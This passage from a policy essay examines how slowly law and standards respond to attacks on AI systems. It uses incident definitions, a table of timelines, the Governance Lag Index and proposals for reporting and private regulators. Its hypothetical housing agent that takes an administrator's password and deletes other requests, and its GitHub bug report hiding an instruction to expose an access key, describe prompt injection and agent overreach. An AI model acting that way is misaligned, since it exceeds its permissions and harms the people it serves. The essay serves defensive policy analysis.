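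He advises victims to report such an event as a cybersecurity incident because "from your side it is an intrusion". This advice weakens his objection to the definition, because a company that an injected agent has broken into can still use the ordinary rules on intrusions, whatever the October practices exclude. It may lose the help that the practices recommend for victims of control incidents. The National Law Review reports that this help includes notifying everyone whose systems the agent compromised and sharing timelines and transcripts with them. The agencies could recommend the same help after an injection without changing their definition.

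The definition is hard to apply when an agent following an injected instruction does more than the attacker asked. Suppose the tenant's hidden instruction says only "put my request first", but the association has locked the list for the weekend. The agent finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, unlocks the list and deletes 40 other requests. Nobody told it to take the password or delete anything, so those actions look uninstructed under the main definition, but they look instructed under the footnote because they resulted from the injection.

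The footnote says that such actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, so the agent's overreach could still count as a second cause. That would be the better reading, because the agent might have done the same thing if a member of staff had asked it to put the gas leak first. The developer could test this by replaying the events with that legitimate request. If the agent took the password again, the injection would explain why it started but not why it broke the rules.

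A developer may prefer to blame an incident entirely on an attacker, since a prompt injection is less embarrassing than an agent that steals passwords on its own. Outsiders could check that explanation only if the developer had kept tamper-resistant logs, as the practices recommend. Backdoors would be harder to classify even with good logs, because the footnote covers only intentional ones and an investigator may be unable to tell a planted trigger from unusual behavior the model learned by accident.

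### Who reports, tests and pays

Companies would need to know which events to report. Under the October practices, developers report cybersecurity incidents where the law already requires it, and voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* also mentions a Senate bill that would give the Pentagon's big AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents. If legislators made attacks on AI a separate category, they could require reports from every operator, including the housing association.

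Legislators would first have to decide which attacks must be reported. Requiring reports of every attempt would overwhelm officials with reports of hostile emails that did nothing, while requiring them only for serious harm would miss the tenant's trick if the woman with the gas leak was unhurt. A reasonable compromise would be to require a report of any attack that made a system exceed its permissions or changed a decision about someone's safety. That rule would fit just as well into an existing cybersecurity law, which legislators could probably amend sooner than they could write a new one.

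The choice of category would also affect who does the testing. A security team would check the housing agent's passwords and permissions but might never try a misleading repair request. If regulators treated attacks as one cause of harm among many, a housing inspector could use a test written by an AI institute, a division of labour similar to the one Failure-First proposes for robots. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* recommended that governments provide test beds or enable security audits of models instead of only writing standards. Several regulators could share a test bed, whether or not they treated attacks as a separate category.

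A new category might most help people trying to recover their losses. Suppose the association has one insurance policy for unauthorised access to its computers and another for software malfunctions. The first insurer could refuse to pay because the tenant was entitled to submit a request, and the second because the tenant caused the error deliberately. A recognised definition would let the association buy cover for attacks on its AI agent, though insurers could also use it to exclude such attacks. The National Law Review expects the October definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits even though the practices are voluntary. If they do, an insurer could ask whether an agent's action was "instructed" before anyone had settled what the word means when the agent does more than the attacker requested.

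A separate risk category would not by itself decide who is liable. CSET expects responsibility for security to shift from suppliers to users, because suppliers often can't fully repair their models. The housing association can limit what its agent does, but it can't retrain the model. EU law instead places the main security duties on manufacturers and providers. The workshop's participants noted that in the United States, legal obstacles, including disclaimers of warranty, prevent almost all security cases from producing a clear ruling on liability. They also suggested that a supplier that exaggerated its model's robustness could face a claim for deceptive practices.

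Contracts could divide the cost sooner. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's 2026 workshop identified a need for stronger terms on incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities. A large bank could demand that its supplier pay for losses caused by known attacks. A housing association has much less bargaining power and may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. It would therefore benefit more from a law that made suppliers responsible unless a contract fairly shared the risk.

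## What the cases have in common, and whether the delay can be measured

A law that made suppliers responsible would help the housing association only once it applied, and for most attacks on AI systems that has not happened yet. The table compares six kinds of attack using the seven dates. "General" marks an instrument whose broad wording could cover the attack, and a dash means there appears to be nothing yet.

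| | Adversarial examples | Data poisoning | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks | Attacks on robots run by AI models | Tool poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First publication | 21 December 2013 | June 2012 | 12 September 2022 | December 2022 | 2024 | April 2025 |
| First working attack on a deployed product | 2019 | 2016 | September 2022 | December 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
| First official document | 30 October 2019 | 30 October 2019 | 30 August 2023 | 4 January 2024 | – | January 2026 (general) |
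| First standard | April 2025 (general) | April 2025 | April 2025 (general) | February 2024 (general) | April 2025 (general) | April 2025 (general) |
| Law adopted | 13 June 2024 | 13 June 2024 | 13 June 2024 (general) | 13 June 2024 | June 2023 (general) | 13 June 2024 (general) |
| Law applying | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 (general) | 2 August 2025 | 20 January 2027 (general) | 2 December 2027 (general) |
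| First enforcement | – | – | May 2026 | By 10 January 2025 | – | – |

Neither of the two enforcement actions listed made a supplier strengthen its model. The fine in May 2026 punished Brazilian lawyers who tried to mislead a court's AI, and the US website seizure concerned a group that had allegedly also stolen customers' credentials.

### Quick steps and slow ones

Officials have become much quicker at naming attacks. NIST's first draft taxonomy came 2,139 days after the 2013 paper on adversarial examples and at least 2,678 days after the 2012 paper on poisoning. The British warning about prompt injection took 352 days, and NIST's description of jailbreaks took about a year. The newer attacks worked on popular products from the start, and NIST already had a draft taxonomy to add them to.

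The slow steps are those that require someone to decide how much protection is enough. The European standard meant to supply the detail for Article 15(5) was still a draft more than 4,500 days after the 2013 paper. The AI Act also gives companies time to prepare, and its high-risk duties will first apply 1,267 days after it was signed. Its testing duty for the most powerful general-purpose models applied 415 days after signature, but it doesn't specify what result a model must achieve to pass.

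When authorities acted within days or weeks, they used an existing power against a company they could identify. Fiat Chrysler agreed to recall the Jeep two days after the *Wired* article, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 one day after Amazon's warning, and state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI 18 days after Hugging Face disclosed its breach. Only the Hugging Face case had a confirmed victim. Fiat Chrysler had a repair ready, which made a recall easy to agree on, but Anthropic trained its new classifier only after the Commerce Department's order.

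An existing power isn't enough by itself. NHTSA had one in the case of the altered road signs, but there was no repair for it to demand. These cases are few and all prominent, so they can't show how much each feature matters.

### One number for the whole delay

Failure-First, the project that found no full legal coverage for 36 families of attack, has also tried to measure the delay. Its Governance Lag Index uses four dates: when someone publicly documents a failure, when a non-binding framework acknowledges it, when a legislature passes a binding law, and when an authority becomes able to enforce it. Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, gives the formula:

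GLI = (T_framework − T_doc) + (T_enact − T_framework) + (T_enforce − T_enact)

The framework date appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does the enactment date. Both cancel out, which leaves

GLI = T_enforce − T_doc

The index therefore leaves out everything that happens in between. Suppose researchers publish two attacks on hospital software on 1 January 2020, and regulators can act against both from 1 January 2026. An agency warns hospitals about one attack after a month and about the other after five years. Both attacks score 2,192 days, although hospitals had far longer to protect themselves against the first.

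In a version with 90 events, Failure-First could calculate the index for only 9. The median was 2,032 days, about five and a half years, and the values ranged from 65 to 3,008 days.

The median doesn't measure the response to attacks, because some of the nine cases didn't involve one. The longest delay, 3,008 days, was for COMPAS, software that US courts use in bail and sentencing decisions. Critics documented racial bias in it in 2016, but nobody had attacked it. The shortest, 65 days, was for a recall of Waymo's driverless cars after a near miss with a school bus. The project also counts fatal Tesla crashes among the nine.

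The Waymo case doesn't fit the index's definition either. Under that definition, the delay ends on the day an authority becomes able to act, and NHTSA already had its recall power when it dealt with the Jeep in 2015, so the delay should be zero or less. The project seems to have used the date of the recall instead.

### Two figures that do concern attacks

Failure-First counts 3,362 days from the 2013 paper on adversarial examples to NIST's taxonomy. Counted from 21 December 2013, that period ends on 6 March 2023, two days before NIST issued the draft that replaced its 2019 version. Counting to the 2019 draft instead would shorten the delay by 1,223 days. The taxonomy is also voluntary guidance, so the figure isn't a value of the index under the project's own formula. The delay to the first EU duty will be 5,094 days.

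The project's figure for prompt injection is 1,421 days. Counted from Willison's post, that period ends on 3 August 2026, one day after the AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply. Legislators have since moved the earliest of those duties to 2 December 2027, which would raise the figure to 1,907 days. The relevant duty, in Article 15(5), is worded generally and may not cover prompt injection.

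The project also labels the 1,421 days inconsistently. In an early version with 10 events, they are the time to a published framework. In an update with 133 entries, they are the time to "pending enforcement", and prompt injection is the only case with a fully computable value. The 90-event version has nine such cases and says enforcement against prompt injection has not begun. It also says NIST acknowledged the attack after 136 days, in a general risk-management framework that Wedd describes as high-level guidance.

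### What a median of finished cases hides

The other 81 events have no end date, and leaving them out can badly distort the result. Suppose officials track five attacks. Two cases have ended, after one and three years, and the other three are still open after two, five and six years. The median of the finished cases is two years, although two of the five cases have already been open for at least five years.

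Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They often use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which includes unfinished cases for as long as anyone has observed them:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

S(t) is the estimated share of attacks still waiting after t years. The product is taken over every time up to t when a case ended. At each of those times, dᵢ is the number of cases that ended and nᵢ is the number still under observation just before.

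In the example, one of five cases ends after a year, which leaves 4/5 still open. By the third year, the case observed for only two years has dropped out of the calculation. One of the remaining three ends, so the share still open falls to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. No other case ends, so the estimate is still 53% at six years. On this estimate, more than half of such attacks go without a response for longer than six years, over three times the median delay in the finished cases.

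Failure-First has published its dataset, so someone could try the same calculation on it. The true median might be longer or shorter than 2,032 days, because the delay for an attack documented in 2025 cannot yet have reached five years. The estimate would still be very uncertain, because only nine cases are finished and most of those are probably not attacks.

### Crashes and laboratory papers

Wedd compares AI with older industries and finds that governance responds much more slowly in AI than in aviation. For aviation, he counts about 4.5 months from the first fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018 to the model's worldwide grounding in March 2019. For prompt injection, he counts from the first publication of the attack, before anyone had suffered serious harm, and the delay was more than 40 months and still rising in March 2026.

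A fairer comparison would start both counts at the first warning or both at the first serious harm. Clark and Hadfield (2020) recount in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that in 2011 government investigators found serious faults in the system that let aircraft manufacturers do much of their own safety oversight. The grounding came more than seven years later, though the investigators had criticised the oversight and not the software that later caused the crashes. If the AI count starts with a harmful event, the attorneys general's 18-day response to the Hugging Face breach looks quick.

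Failure-First also compares its median of about 67 months with 12 to 36 months for aviation, but the aviation range is the time needed to approve a new type of aircraft, not to respond to a danger. The project gives a range of 36 to 84 months for new classes of drug and says drug regulation moves faster, but its AI median falls within that range.

Wedd is right that companies often learn of a flaw months before the public does, so public dates make the delay look shorter than it is. This happened with both the Jeep and EchoLeak. Failure-First is also right that a general framework can exist before an attack without anybody knowing how to apply it. The Machinery Regulation may turn out to be an example.

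Wedd acknowledges that the index still needs validation. The ten-event version called for at least 30 events with complete dates before anyone drew firmer conclusions, and the 90-event version has only nine such events. For now, a separate figure for each pair of dates is more useful than the index, with "at least" in front of the figure for any delay that has not ended. A minister could then see whether officials were slow to warn people or the standard was late.

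### When waiting is reasonable

A long delay can be sensible if criminals rarely use the attack. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial machine learning. The title refers to the gradient calculations used in methods such as the fast gradient sign method.

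The researchers searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incidents caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the model was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the others and found tricks that had been around for decades.

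Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers favor simple methods because they cost less. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing, and the third-placed team submitted its solution first. A criminal who can fool a filter with an old trick has little reason to pay for a mathematically sophisticated attack. But the evidence came from one database and one company, and the researchers concede in their slides that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

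Some later work supports them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network intrusions. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese for the lack of real cases, so it is not independent confirmation. The practical reason it adds is that outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and usually can't test inputs on it. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) concludes that attacks which change a single pixel are mostly of theoretical interest, because camera noise or image compression can easily undo the change.

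Prompt injection is different because anyone who can write a sentence can try it. We would therefore expect real attackers to use it, and there is now evidence that they do.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two other search services, and confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions. In the main search, site operators had placed about 81% of the instructions on their own sites. Many were meant to protect content or expose bots, while about 1,500 were meant to manipulate somebody's reputation. In 5,200 trials, 13 models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when they received the page with its structure intact.

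In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked for hidden instructions on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. They found 43 attacks among 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments, or about one in 3.3 million. The rate of hidden text addressed to AI more than doubled in four months, but most of that text came from projects instructing their own agents, so attacks did not necessarily double.

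Rare attacks can still be serious. More than half of the 43 attacks targeted agents that project maintainers used to sort reports, review code or run automated checks. In July 2026, for example, somebody hid an instruction in an ordinary-looking bug report for a Google programming tool, telling the project's AI agent to expose an access key. The researchers could also have missed attacks, since they searched only hidden comments on these pages.

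When researchers replayed the attacks on five models, one small model carried out 19% of them. None succeeded once the researchers removed hidden comments from the text. This defence is so simple that there is little reason to wait for a serious theft before telling companies to use it. The drawback is that many projects use hidden comments to coordinate their own agents.

### Why acting early can be cheaper

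Scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. Clark and Hadfield cite 2011 work on it by Marchant and colleagues, and argue that governments have neither the speed nor the money to keep up with AI. David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

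The Jeep case shows that it is harder to fix products already in use than to change new ones. The manufacturer could put improved radios into new vehicles on the production line, but it needed a recall and two years to repair nearly all the older vehicles. A hospital that has organized its daily work around an AI assistant would face a similar problem if a regulator later told it to remove the assistant's access to patient files.

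Wedd warns that a law that takes 24 months to pass will probably regulate an obsolete design. A duty to limit what a model can access would stay useful longer than a fixed technical test.

The two arguments conflict less if governments start with duties that are cheap and easy to reverse. They could require tests and records as soon as an attack is public, and require resistance to the attack once a workable defence exists. Even early tests should resemble the product's real use. Morshed and colleagues suggest testing software that reads uploaded medical scans against digitally altered images, and testing systems with cameras against alterations that work in the physical world as well. A car manufacturer would then not have to redesign its cameras because of a one-pixel attack that works only in a laboratory.

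### Making companies report attacks

Wedd proposes mandatory incident reporting, so that regulators learn of failures without relying on volunteers or the press. Under Morshed and colleagues' proposal, companies would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, describing the effects and what they had done to limit them. Part of this already exists in the EU, where manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026.

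Reporting would shorten the time between a real attack and an official warning. If three hospitals reported that altered scans had fooled the same software, a regulator could warn other hospitals that week. Reporting would also test the argument for waiting, which depends heavily on the lack of known incidents. But a hospital can't report an attack it mistakes for an ordinary error, and reports alone won't produce a standard.

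Wedd's models for compulsory reporting include the US Aviation Safety Action Program, which is voluntary. The program offers airline employees some protection from punishment to encourage them to report safety problems. AI engineers may need similar protection, because they often know about a failure before their company has decided whether to disclose it.

### A list that officials can update

Morshed and colleagues also want public registries of serious model vulnerabilities, similar to the CVE catalogue. Legislators could go further and require companies to test their products against a list of attacks that an agency updates every year, so that companies would have to test for new attacks without a new law.

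If the agency reviewed the list every January and gave companies 180 days to run new tests, an attack published just after one review would be considered a year later, and the duty to test for it would begin after about 545 days at most. That is less than a third of the 1,907 days between Willison's post and the AI Act's first high-risk duties. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the agency recognises the attack at the first opportunity, whereas NIST took 479 days to include prompt injection in a finished taxonomy.

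UN Regulation 155 already makes car manufacturers consider every threat in an annex, and its weakness with altered road signs is a warning that companies may concentrate on the listed threats and neglect the rest. The agency would also need limits on its power, such as public consultation and a right of appeal, because each new entry would cost companies money. The agency should not require complete resistance to an attack that nobody can fully prevent.

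### Private regulators and the drone example

Clark and Hadfield propose using private regulators. A government would decide what results it wanted and license several organisations to achieve them. Companies would have to buy regulation from one of them but could switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and the government could suspend or revoke the licence of any that missed its targets.

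Their worked example is adversarial attacks on commercial drones. An aviation agency or a city might set a limit on how often attacks can succeed. A licensed regulator would then test each drone's model before use on a private set of altered images the manufacturer had never seen. The regulator could add a newly published attack to the set within days. The government would audit the regulators, and could cap their market shares and make them hand over test results when a customer switched regulators.

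This could shorten the slowest steps, since private regulators could develop and revise tests without a standards committee. The danger is that manufacturers would choose the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield illustrate this with the credit-rating agencies that gave top ratings to risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The companies selling the investments paid for the ratings, and the government barely supervised the agencies.

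A scheme for auditing medical devices is more encouraging. Manufacturers pay private auditors, regulators in five countries accept the same audit, and officials check the auditors' work. Participation rose from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 by August 2018. That is good evidence that companies will use such a system, but Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to say whether the scheme worked.

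Competing regulators would suit drones better than the most powerful AI models. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that competition is difficult when only two or three companies develop a technology, because each regulator needs several customers and must be able to lose some. Drone regulators would be hard to judge, though, because even an ineffective one will have a perfect record if nobody happens to attack the drones for a year.

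The government would therefore have to organise attacks of its own, as Clark and Hadfield suggest. It would also have to decide how many altered images a drone may misread before the drone's regulator loses its licence. The European standard largely leaves the equivalent decision to the companies that sell the systems.
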